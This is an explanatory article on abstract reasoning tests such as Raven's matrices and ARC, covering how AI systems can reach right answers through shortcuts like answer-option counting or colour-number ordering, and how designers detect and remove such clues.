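# Shortcuts in AI reasoning tests and the validity of intelligence tests for machines

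## The puzzles, and why machines are given them

Abstract reasoning tests are sets of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few figures and uses it to supply a missing one. Psychologists have given such puzzles to people since the 1930s to estimate intelligence. AI researchers now give them to machines, and on several of the best-known tests the best AI systems score at least as well as the average person. A right answer can come from the rule the puzzle's designer intended or from some other pattern in the test that happens to give the same answer. Researchers call the use of such a pattern a shortcut when it replaces the ability the test is supposed to measure. A machine and a person can therefore get the same score for quite different reasons.

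### Matrix puzzles and fluid intelligence

The older format is the matrix puzzle, which shows a grid of figures, usually three by three, with one missing. The solver picks the missing figure from a set of options, often eight. The best-known collection, Raven's Progressive Matrices, dates from 1936 and has 60 puzzles in order of increasing difficulty. Here is a small example in words instead of drawings.

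| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | one white circle | two grey circles | three black circles |
| Middle row | one grey square | two black squares | three white squares |
| Bottom row | one black triangle | two white triangles | ? |

Shape stays the same along each row, so the missing figure consists of triangles. The number goes up by one from left to right, so there are three of them. Each row has white, grey and black once, and the bottom row already has black and white, so the answer is three grey triangles. The wrong options in such a puzzle are usually near misses, such as three white triangles (right shape and number, wrong shading) or two grey ones. Harder items combine more rules, or apply different rules to different parts of a figure. Much of the difficulty is that solvers have to work out for themselves which features matter.

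Psychologists use these puzzles to estimate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little help from learned knowledge. Raymond Cattell introduced the term in the 1940s, along with crystallized intelligence, which covers the knowledge and skills a person has built up. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) illustrates the difference with a problem about a network of points and lines. The task is to colour each point in one of two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Someone who knows the theorem that this is impossible if the network has a loop of odd length can spot such a loop and answer at once, so their correct answer is mostly evidence of knowledge. Someone who does not know the theorem has to reason the problem through.

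A vocabulary test has the same problem, since it measures schooling and reading along with any reasoning it requires. Matrix puzzles contain no words, and psychologists can give them to five-year-olds and to the elderly. Cattell tried to make a test free of cultural influence in 1949, but his attempt mainly persuaded later scholars that this is hard to achieve. Psychologists also use matrix puzzles for a statistical reason. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others that look unrelated. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman explained this by a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*, and Raven's matrices are a standard way to estimate it. The estimate assumes that the people taking the test have not practised for it.

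### From intelligence tests to ARC

The idea of giving intelligence tests to machines dates back to a 1964 proposal, according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by the AI researcher François Chollet. Around the same time, a program called ANALOGY was solving geometric puzzles of the kind found in such tests. Chollet thought the approach had failed, because a developer can study a published test, work out the general form of its puzzles and write the solution into a program. The program's high score then reflects the developer's problem-solving rather than its own.

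Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because enough training data or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill. He used chess as an example. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it, and the skill is good evidence of that ability. A chess program may owe its skill to its programmers, or to more training than any person could get through. On Chollet's view, intelligence is a matter of how efficiently a system learns a new skill from little experience, so a test of it needs problems that neither the system nor its developer has seen before.

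Matrix puzzles were still a good place to start. They require little knowledge, so a system trained on most of the internet should have less of an advantage. Designers can give each item a new rule, which limits how much memorization helps. People find the puzzles easy, so a machine's failure suggests that it lacks something people have. Chollet kept these features but changed the format to create the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

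ARC consists of grid puzzles. Each has a few demonstration pairs, about three on average, and each pair shows a coloured grid before and after some transformation. The solver then gets a new grid, the test input, and must apply the same transformation to it. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has no options to choose from and must construct the whole answer, including its height and width. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

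In one very simple puzzle of this type, each row of coloured cells turns into a single cell. The intended rule is to keep the colour of the middle cell. If the test input were red, red, green, blue, blue, the right answer would be one green cell. In another puzzle, the grid holds several shapes, and the transformation removes the top and bottom shapes, whatever their size or colour.

Even puzzles like these assume some knowledge, and Chollet set out to list all of it. The list follows what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The first is the idea of an object. Cells that touch or share a colour form one object, which persists when another covers part of it, and objects can affect each other on contact. The list also includes counting,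 sorting, comparing, and simple addition and subtraction, with quantities no larger than about ten, as well as simple geometry, such as lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside something. Chollet added the idea of a goal because some transformations look most natural as a purposeful act, such as a line going around obstacles to reach a target. The list excludes language, pictures of real things and everyday facts.

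Chollet also avoided generating the puzzles by computer. The generating program would probably be short, and a developer who reconstructed it could solve every puzzle it had made. People wrote most of ARC by hand, and Chollet kept 200 of its 1,000 puzzles secret.

How easy people find the puzzles depends on who is tested. Two people tested on the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%. But the post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* also cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles. About ten workers tried each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases. "Easy for people" therefore means that some untrained person can solve any given puzzle, usually quickly, not that a typical person can solve them all. A machine can beat the human average and still miss puzzles that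 many people get right.

### The later versions, and ConceptARC

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, after AI systems had begun to do well on the first version. The format is the same but the puzzles are harder. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, says on its *ARC-AGI-2* page that some puzzles contain symbols that stand for something beyond their shape, some need several interacting rules at once, and in others the context decides which rule applies. The designers also removed puzzles of a kind that brute-force search had solved. More than 400 members of the public tried the candidate puzzles, and each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people within two attempts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts the average test-taker's score at 60%. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) estimates that a puzzle from the first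 version takes a person about 30 seconds and one from the second about 300.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a different sort of test, in which the solver plays small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. There are no instructions, so the solver has to discover both how each game works and what counts as winning. The Foundation scores each level by dividing a human benchmark for the number of actions by the machine's number and squaring the result, so a machine that takes 100 actions where the benchmark is 10 gets 1%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the leading models scored below 1% when the test came out, and that the best had reached 81.2% on the standard setup by December 2026.

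ConceptARC is a separate set of 480 grid puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. It has 30 puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The puzzles are deliberately simple, and each is built around a single known concept, so researchers can check whether a solver found that concept or something else. This is much harder with ARC itself, because its puzzles mix ideas. Beger, Yi and colleagues chose ConceptARC for this reason in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025).

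### What goes into a score

Most of the recent scores come from reasoning models. These are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, with extra training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou write that these models can also search for promising solutions while working on a problem, at a higher cost per answer. The amount of work can vary enormously. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, the version built for longer reasoning, used 138,000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots the same model several times, once for each level of reasoning effort, and a score reported without that level is hard to interpret.

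Scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed. Pass@1 is the share of puzzles that a solver gets right with a single attempt. Pass@2 gives credit if either of two attempts is right, and this is the usual rule for ARC-AGI-1 and 2 (Chollet's original design allowed three). Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 60% and makes its two attempts independently. If its chance of success is 60% on every puzzle, it fails both times on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them, so its pass@2 is 84%. If instead it always solves the same 60% of the puzzles, its pass@2 is still 60%. Real models fall somewhere between, so a machine's pass@2 score isn't directly comparable to a pass@1 score for people.

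A person looks at a picture of coloured squares, but a model usually gets text, with each grid written as a table of whole numbers from 0 to 9 that stand for colours. Many current models accept images too, and some researchers test them both ways.

The puzzle sets also differ in who has seen them. Public sets are open to everyone, including developers who collect training data. Private sets stay with the organisers. Semi-private sets are unpublished, but testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers, so they may have leaked. ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize matched them closely enough to expect a system's scores to be within one percentage point of each other, unless the system has been fitted to the puzzles available to it. A clearly higher score on the public set is therefore a warning sign of such fitting.

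### The scores so far

For years, AI systems seemed far from solving ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 contest, which offered a grand prize for passing 85%, the best entry reached about 54%. It used a language model that was trained further on each puzzle's demonstrations before answering. Shortly afterwards, Chollet and colleagues tested o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model, and it scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. These scores are not fully comparable with the contest results, because o3-preview did not qualify for the contest and faced a different, semi-private set of 100 puzzles. It also cost about $4,500 a puzzle, according to Vahdati and colleagues. Still, Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

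AI systems have since largely solved the first two versions of the test. By early 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96% on ARC-AGI-1, for about $7 a puzzle, and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The contest entries, which have to run on limited hardware, took longer to catch up. The best of them scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but in December 2026 Faisal reported four teams above 85% on its private set. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that was built on an openly available model and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard.

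Chollet proposed ARC as a measure of "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". If it is one, machines now have a good deal of that ability. But ARC scores only the final grid, which does not show how the solver arrived at it. Beger and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, the solver's score, from competence, the ability the score is supposed to reflect. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions what a high score shows, now that models can solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

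## What counts as a shortcut

Researchers were asking how machines arrive at right answers well before any machine could solve ARC. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. It collects cases, many of them from image recognition, in which a program did well on a test for the wrong reason. One program detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

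### A definition

In a toy problem from the same article, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use their position instead of their shape.

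Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn by how widely each one works. Many rules, such as answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel, fail even on the training pictures. Others fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same kind, a problem called overfitting. A shortcut works on new pictures of the same kind but fails when the pictures change systematically, while the intended rule still works after such a change. A network's score on ordinary test pictures therefore can't show whether it learned a shortcut or the intended rule. In the toy problem, at least three rules pass the ordinary test. One uses shape, one uses location, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars.

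This leaves open which changes a rule must still work after, since no rule works after all of them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers on shortcuts and related problems and found that researchers rarely specify the conditions to which a rule should generalise. For reasoning puzzles, a fairly natural answer is any change to features that the intended rule does not use. If the intended rule concerns position, for instance, recolouring the shapes should make no difference.

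A solver uses a shortcut if it gets right answers by relying on some regularity in the test items, and would start getting them wrong if someone removed that regularity but kept the intended rule. Whether a regularity counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for. Location was a shortcut in the star-and-moon problem because the researchers wanted to test shape recognition, but it would have been the right thing to learn in a test of spatial position.

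### Errors, memory and other methods

Unlike a plain error, a shortcut usually gives the right answer, and when it fails, it fails predictably. For example, a solver using the location rule will always label a star in the top left corner a moon. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as generalising in an unintended direction rather than failing to generalise. Wrong answers can therefore help show which rule a solver used. If a wrong grid is exactly what a rival rule would produce, the solver probably used that rule. If the grid is right except for one cell, the solver probably had the right rule and made a mistake applying it.

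Memorising an answer differs from using a shortcut. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as the near-exact reproduction of text that a model has seen before, which typically works only if the wording changes little. A shortcut also works on items that the solver has never seen, provided they share the regularity it relies on. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who learns a chapter on Hannibal by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam. Although Bob memorises a lot, he is using a shortcut, because he has not seen the questions and so isn't repeating stored answers. His method works for any exam that asks for isolated facts, but would typically fail if the teacher set an essay. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. It makes memorised answers possible, but does not show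 how the model reached a particular answer.

Finally, a solver may use a different method that is just as general as the intended one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use addition as an example. A model that has learned a general procedure for adding can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a model that only stores a huge table of sums cannot, because it has nothing to go on when a sum is missing. The model with the general procedure has not taken a shortcut by any reasonable definition, since no change to the numbers would make it fail.

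### Why a right answer does not identify the rule

Applied to grid puzzles, the problem takes the form of a short argument:

1. A few demonstrations fit many different rules.
2. The score depends only on the output for the test grid, not on the rule behind it.
3. Some of the rules that fit the demonstrations also give the right output for the test grid, though they would give different outputs for other grids.
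4. A right output therefore does not identify the rule that the solver used.

The first premise is true of any finite set of examples. Bell and Wang likewise point out that infinitely many functions fit the training data perfectly. The second premise describes how ARC-style tests work. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) notes that these tests provide the right outputs but not the rules, which makes it hard to check whether a model has learned the intended logic. Only the third premise needs an example.

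Suppose each grid contains three upright bars, each one cell wide, and the output is a single coloured cell. One solver thinks the output has the colour of the tallest bar, while another thinks it has the colour of the leftmost.

| Grid | Left bar | Middle bar | Right bar | Tallest-bar rule | Leftmost-bar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | yellow, 4 cells | blue, 2 cells | red, 1 cell | yellow | yellow |
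| Demonstration 2 | green, 5 cells | red, 2 cells | blue, 3 cells | green | green |
| Demonstration 3 | cyan, 3 cells | red, 1 cell | grey, 2 cells | cyan | cyan |
| Test grid A | orange, 4 cells | red, 1 cell | green, 2 cells | orange | orange |
| Test grid B | blue, 1 cell | green, 4 cells | red, 2 cells | green | blue |

The demonstrations give no reason to prefer either rule. If the designer had the tallest bar in mind and used test grid A, both solvers would score full marks. Only test grid B separates them. A designer who happens to draw the tallest bar first in every demonstration will tend to do so in the test grid too, so the two rules are more likely to agree there than by chance.

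The demonstrations in real puzzles can also fit more than one rule. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a puzzle in which blue lines point towards red boxes, and a box turns blue if the extended lines go through it, or perhaps if they merely touch it. The tested system's first attempt followed one reading and its second followed the other. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a program reproduced every demonstration of a puzzle but failed the test because the test grid had extra pixels in line with some rays, which no demonstration had shown.

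Designers can reduce the ambiguity. In *ARCANA* (2026), another set of grid puzzles, they look for rival rules and add or change demonstrations to exclude them. If several rules still fit, they count the most human one as correct. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles by computer, checked them all by hand, and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations. But designers can only exclude the rival rules they think of, and a machine may find others.

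Another remedy is to use more test grids per puzzle. ConceptARC's 480 puzzles are 160 sets of demonstrations with three test grids each. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that a system solved only one or two of the three grids in 52 of the 160 sets, and takes this as evidence that the system did not apply the same transformation to all three. Mondorf and colleagues used ten test grids per puzzle. The best of the openly available models they tested got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

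Unreliable rules could produce that gap, but so could simple slips in applying the right rule. A model that had the right rule for 71% of the puzzles, and applied it correctly nine times out of ten, would get 64% of the grids right and complete about 25% of the puzzles. A model can also get every grid in a puzzle right by using a shortcut. Beger and colleagues describe a ConceptARC puzzle in which the solver has to find the bottom shape in an overlapping pile. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This works for the demonstrations and all the test grids of that puzzle, because a partly covered shape shows fewer of its cells, but it would fail on very similar puzzles.

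The argument applies to people too, since a right answer doesn't identify the rule a person used either. But psychologists know a good deal about which rules come naturally to people, and much less of that knowledge applies to a language model. The argument also doesn't show that models actually use shortcuts. A right answer is still some evidence for the intended rule, because it eliminates every rule that would have given a different output. An ARC answer eliminates more rules than a multiple-choice answer because the solver has to get the whole grid right.

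### When the solver sees numbers instead of colours

The bar puzzle has a third solution that can't be seen in the coloured picture. In the usual text format, blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3, yellow is 4, grey is 5, orange is 7 and cyan is 8. In all three demonstrations, the output is the colour with the highest number. This rule gives orange for test grid A and green for test grid B, the same as the tallest-bar rule. The colours would have to change to separate the two rules. If the blue bar in test grid B were cyan, the tallest-bar rule would still give green, but the highest-number rule would give cyan.

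Models do propose rules like this. In the ConceptARC puzzle where the top and bottom shapes disappear, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Beger and colleagues classified this rule as correct-unintended, meaning that it fits all of the demonstrations but isn't the intended rule. It gave the wrong output for the test grid, so it wasn't a successful shortcut. The terms "correct-unintended rule" and "shortcut" therefore overlap but don't mean the same thing, since a correct-unintended rule only has to fit the demonstrations.

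The number rule is arguably a fair reading of the input, because the model receives a table of digits, and digits have an order. One number being larger than another is as much a fact about the input as one bar being longer than another. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use the same rules if they saw digits instead of colours, which nobody has tested. But they argue that other researchers have taken high scores on this same text format as evidence of human-like abstraction, and that this inference fails if the solver is relying on the digits.

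Both points seem right. The rule may be a sensible guess and still be a shortcut, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the solver was being unreasonable. Using the order of the digits is legitimate if the test is supposed to measure how well a system finds patterns in tables of numbers. But if it is supposed to measure reasoning about objects and their positions, the order is an arbitrary feature of the format, and numbering the colours differently would change the rule's answers. Beger and colleagues made a similar change by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, and GPT-5.2 scored lower on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

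The format can also affect which rule a model prefers when no hidden code is involved. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, gave three models problems with no right answer, presenting the objects either as photographs of toys or as short descriptions such as "a red cube". In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. It could go by shape and answer "dax", or go by colour and answer "fep". In the second task, the model saw three objects of the same shape and colour under one made-up name, and had to say whether the name also applied to an object that matched them only in shape or only in colour. In the third, it had to pick the odd one out from a set in which one object had a unique shape and another a unique colour.

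The models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini) generally preferred shape to colour, as people do from a young age. In both naming tasks, the preference was stronger with photographs than with text. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini showed the same pattern, but the other two preferred shape more strongly with text, although this reversal was statistically significant only for Claude. Models were also more likely to go by whichever of the two features the description mentioned first. Allen and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people write. A photograph shows every feature, while a writer tends to mention what is relevant, so a model may treat the first feature as the important one. They did not test this explanation.

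These experiments were small, used simple objects and models that are now old, and did not involve grid puzzles. But they show that the same objects can lead a model to different rules depending on how it receives them. An ARC designer sees a coloured picture in which shapes stand out at once. A model given the puzzle as text gets the colour numbers directly but must work out the shapes from their positions, so the rule that seems obvious to the designer may not be the obvious one in the text.

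### Does it matter who intended the rule?

Researchers disagree about how to judge a rule that works well but isn't the one the designer intended. One position is that only the intended rule shows abstract reasoning of the kind ARC is about. On this view, a solver that completes the puzzles without using the core knowledge behind them has not shown the human-like ability Chollet set out to measure, however high its score. Beger and colleagues, who come closest to this position, add that people will find it easier to work with systems that share human concepts, because such systems can generalise and explain themselves in ways people understand. But Beger and colleagues don't regard unintended rules as incorrect, and they accept that unfamiliar kinds of reasoning can be an advantage, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences.

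The other position is that a rule that generalises is good enough, even if the test's designers did not intend it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a system's method is. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to treat any difference from the human method as a sign that a machine's solution lacks generality. In the bar puzzle, a person would probably look for the tallest bar, while a program might count the cells of each colour. When the bars are one cell wide, the two methods always agree, and it is hard to see why counting should show less ability.

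In their review, Bell and Wang found that 44% of the papers faulted a correlation for not generalising and 18% for not being what a person would use. They identify a weakness in each standard. The human standard requires a reliable account of how people solve the task, which often doesn't exist, and visual perception varies between cultures. The generality standard requires a decision about how far a rule has to generalise. For example, counting cells works as well as finding the tallest bar unless the test includes a short bar three cells wide.

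The two positions agree about many cases. Both would reject a table of stored answers, and both would reject the highest-number rule as evidence of reasoning about objects, since it fails when the colours change. They make different predictions about a solver whose unintended rule still works after every change that doesn't affect the intended rule. If the intended concepts are what matters, this solver should do worse than one with the intended rule on new puzzles about the same concept, such as puzzles with piles of coins instead of bars. If generality is what matters, the two solvers should do about equally well.

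A second test uses ambiguous puzzles. Suppose a solver gives a wrong answer that follows from a reasonable rival rule, and the designer then adds a demonstration that excludes that rule. A solver that lacked only information should now find the intended rule, while one that lacks the concept should often come up with another unintended rule.

No study has settled the matter, but Mondorf and colleagues found some relevant evidence in the internal states that models form when they process a puzzle. Puzzles with similar states tended to involve the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside", had less influence on which puzzles had similar states. This suggests that models do form general categories, but not always the ones that the test is built around. The evidence is indirect, because a category can be present in a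 model's internal states without affecting its answer.

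## Clues in the answer choices of matrix puzzles

Both solvers had to look at the grids in the bar puzzle, but a solver can sometimes pick the right option in a matrix puzzle without looking at the grid. The wrong options usually differ only slightly from the right one, so the right figure can end up as the one that all the others resemble.

### Finding the answer by counting

In this constructed example, the right option is a large black triangle, and each of the seven wrong options changes one of its attributes.

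| Option | Size | Colour | Shape | What differs from the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | black | square | shape |
| B | small | black | triangle | size |
| C | large | white | triangle | colour |
| D | large | black | triangle | nothing |
| E | large | black | circle | shape |
| F | medium | black | triangle | size |
| G | large | black | star | shape |
| H | large | grey | triangle | colour |

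"Large" appears in six of the eight options, "black" in six and "triangle" in five, while every other value appears once. A solver that picks the most common size, colour and shape arrives at option D. This method works on every puzzle whose wrong options are made the same way, whereas random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The method is a shortcut because it would fail if someone replaced the wrong options without changing the grid.

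Psychologists found this flaw in tests for people decades ago. *Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) gave three formal principles for deducing the right answer from the options alone and applied them to two intelligence tests. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* (Pallentin, Danner and Rummel, 2023) cites an analysis of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder version of Raven's test, in which counting repeated features identified the right option for about half of the puzzles. Counting alone would therefore solve about 18 of the test's 36 scored puzzles, compared with 4 or 5 for random guessing among the eight options. In four other matrix tests, solvers can find the right answer from the options alone for 35% to 75% of the puzzles, depending on the test.

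Many people work backwards from the options, crossing out those that clearly don't fit, though they rarely ignore the grid completely. This takes less effort than working out the answer first, and people with lower ability do it more often. Pallentin and colleagues argue that it makes scores less informative about reasoning, but the effect seems limited. They built a new test, the HeiQ, in which counting does not work. Among 76 people who took both tests, HeiQ scores correlated at 0.81 with scores on Raven's Advanced matrices, so people ranked in much the same order with the clue removed.

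There is less reason to expect this of a neural network trained on thousands of matrix puzzles. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the right option, and counting is far simpler than finding the rules in a grid. According to *Unicode Analogies* (Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, 2023), a dataset called PGM was the first large collection of computer-generated matrix puzzles. RAVEN, published in 2019 and named after the human test, added more varied rules and layouts to discourage memorisation, and many groups then competed for the highest accuracy on it. Citing their earlier study of RAVEN, Spratley and colleagues say that networks in this field have exploited biases in the answer options, and that the researchers who published the results did not know this at the time.

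### Withholding the puzzle

Researchers can check for clues in the answer choices by training a new solver on the choices alone, without the puzzle grids, and testing it on the choices from puzzles it has not seen. If the solver scores above chance, the choices contain a clue.

The method was already common in language research. In one standard task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports how a system that saw only the second sentence performed on ten datasets for this task, and recommends this check for every new dataset.

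Spratley and colleagues ran the control on their own matrix puzzles, which use characters from the world's writing systems and have four options. A network given only the options scored 27.0% on average, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But it scored 34.0% on puzzles about overall properties of a character, such as its size or the amount of ink. The same type of network scored 35.1% on those puzzles when given the whole puzzle, so adding the grid raised the score by about one percentage point. The best network reached 39.3%. Part of a test can therefore contain clues even when the average score is near chance and the designers have tried to prevent them, as Spratley and colleagues did by limiting how often any one value could appear among the candidate wrong options.

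The control's result also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model only the options from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. The model got 23% right when they asked it to choose and 41% after they trained it on the options of other questions from the test, compared with 10% by chance. On MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, a model trained the same way got 51% without seeing the image or the question.

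Some attempts to improve tests have made the problem worse. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the four-option test MMLU, includes extra wrong options written by a language model, which should have made guessing less likely to succeed. But the options-only model's advantage over chance was more than twice as large on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, where it scored 39% and chance is 25%. Another group had released GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the language test HellaSwag. Models did less well on GoldenSwag when asked to choose from the options alone, but this is a weaker control than training a model on the options. After such training, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

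### What the control can prove

A high score on the control shows that a clue exists, but not that any particular system used it when given the whole puzzle. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the two-sentence task. A model that saw only the second sentence got 70% right, so there was a strong clue. They then took items that could be solved from such clues and rewrote the other part of each so that a different answer became correct. A model that relied on the clue would have kept its old answer. The model that saw everything usually switched, with an accuracy of at least 75% on seven of the eight types of change. Its accuracy on the remaining type was only 42%, so the clue may still have had some influence.

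A simple perturbation test can apply the same check to the puzzle in the table. The test keeps the eight options but changes the grid so that the large black square becomes correct. A solver that counts will still choose the triangle, while a solver that reads the grid should change its answer.

Without such a check, the control's score only sets a rough limit on what the clue could explain. Suppose counting solves half of the puzzles in a test and a system scores 90%. The system must have solved many of the other puzzles in some other way, but it may have used counting on all of the first half or none of it. Subtracting 50% from 90% would therefore not give the system's "real" ability.

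A test can contain a shortcut even if a control that uses only part of each item doesn't detect one. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) planted one code word in each sentence of two-sentence test items, so that the answer could be worked out from the two words together but not from either alone. A system that saw only one sentence could do no better than guess, while one that saw both could score 100% without understanding either. Matrix puzzles could have the same flaw if, for example, the right option were always the only one that did not already appear in the grid. A solver shown only the options could not exploit this, but one shown the whole puzzle could, without finding any of the rules.

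Researchers also dispute whether success on the control is always a bad sign. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the options from three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, without the questions, and all of them beat chance. The researchers then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces on school science questions. Some models had used superficial cues. One chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item not found in a kitchen, and the model stopped getting the question right when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, rejected false statements, or worked out what the missing question probably was. When they guessed at the question and chose the right option, their guess matched the real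 question 83% of the time. The researchers conclude that beating chance without the question can reflect the skills a test is meant to measure. They treat the traces as soft evidence, however, because a trace may not show how the model chose.

This defence works less well for matrix puzzles. A well-informed reader can reconstruct a science question from the facts in its options, but can infer very little about the rules in a grid from eight shapes in different sizes and colours. A solver that counts has arguably made a clever inference about how people write wrong options, but it has not done the reasoning the puzzle is supposed to require.

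### Balancing the options

Designers can remove the counting clue by giving each attribute two values and using every combination as an answer choice. For example, shapes that are large or small, black or white, and triangles or squares give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. Each value appears in exactly four of them, so counting the most common values doesn't reveal the answer.

Each pair of values also appears equally often, with two large black figures, two large white ones, and so on. Counting therefore doesn't help even a solver who has worked out part of the puzzle. If the solver knows that the answer is a triangle, four options remain, of which two are large and two small, two black and two white. The solver can only guess among them, with a 25% chance of success, or 50% after working out a second attribute.

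Pallentin and colleagues used this design for the HeiQ's three-rule puzzles. It also makes wrong answers informative. If the right answer is a large black triangle and someone picks the small black triangle, they have probably understood the rules for colour and shape but not the one for size. Among 72 people who took both tests, HeiQ scores predicted school grades better than Raven's Advanced matrices did, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.38 in absolute value, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

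Balancing removes the clue within each puzzle, but a trained network may still find patterns across puzzles, for instance if black is the right colour more often than white. So a balanced test still needs the control in which the puzzle is withheld. Eight options can also vary at most three features independently. If a puzzle has five rules that each determine a different feature, at least two of those features must be the same in all the options or depend on the others, and the solver can skip the corresponding rules.

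An experiment with 151 students suggests that this second limit matters in practice. *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices* (Becker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) gave three groups the same 38 puzzles with different ways of answering. One group chose from balanced options, another chose from options that each broke one or more of the rules, plus an "all wrong" option, and the third built the answer from a set of symbols.

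| Way of answering | Average share solved | Share solved, the two five-rule puzzles | Correlation with an intelligence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced options | 58% | 56% and 58% | 0.53 |
| Rule-breaking options | 54% | 36% and 38% | 0.12 |
| Built by the solver | 44% | 23% and 21% | 0.61 |

The balanced version was the easiest, especially on the puzzles with the most rules. Students who had to build their answers found puzzles with more rules harder, but with balanced options this relationship was weak and not statistically significant. This is expected if the options let students ignore some of the rules.

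The correlations with the intelligence test are less certain, because only 96 students took it, spread over the three groups. Scores from building the answer correlated significantly more strongly with the test than scores from choosing among rule-breaking options. They also correlated more strongly than scores from choosing among balanced options, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

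### Constructing the answer

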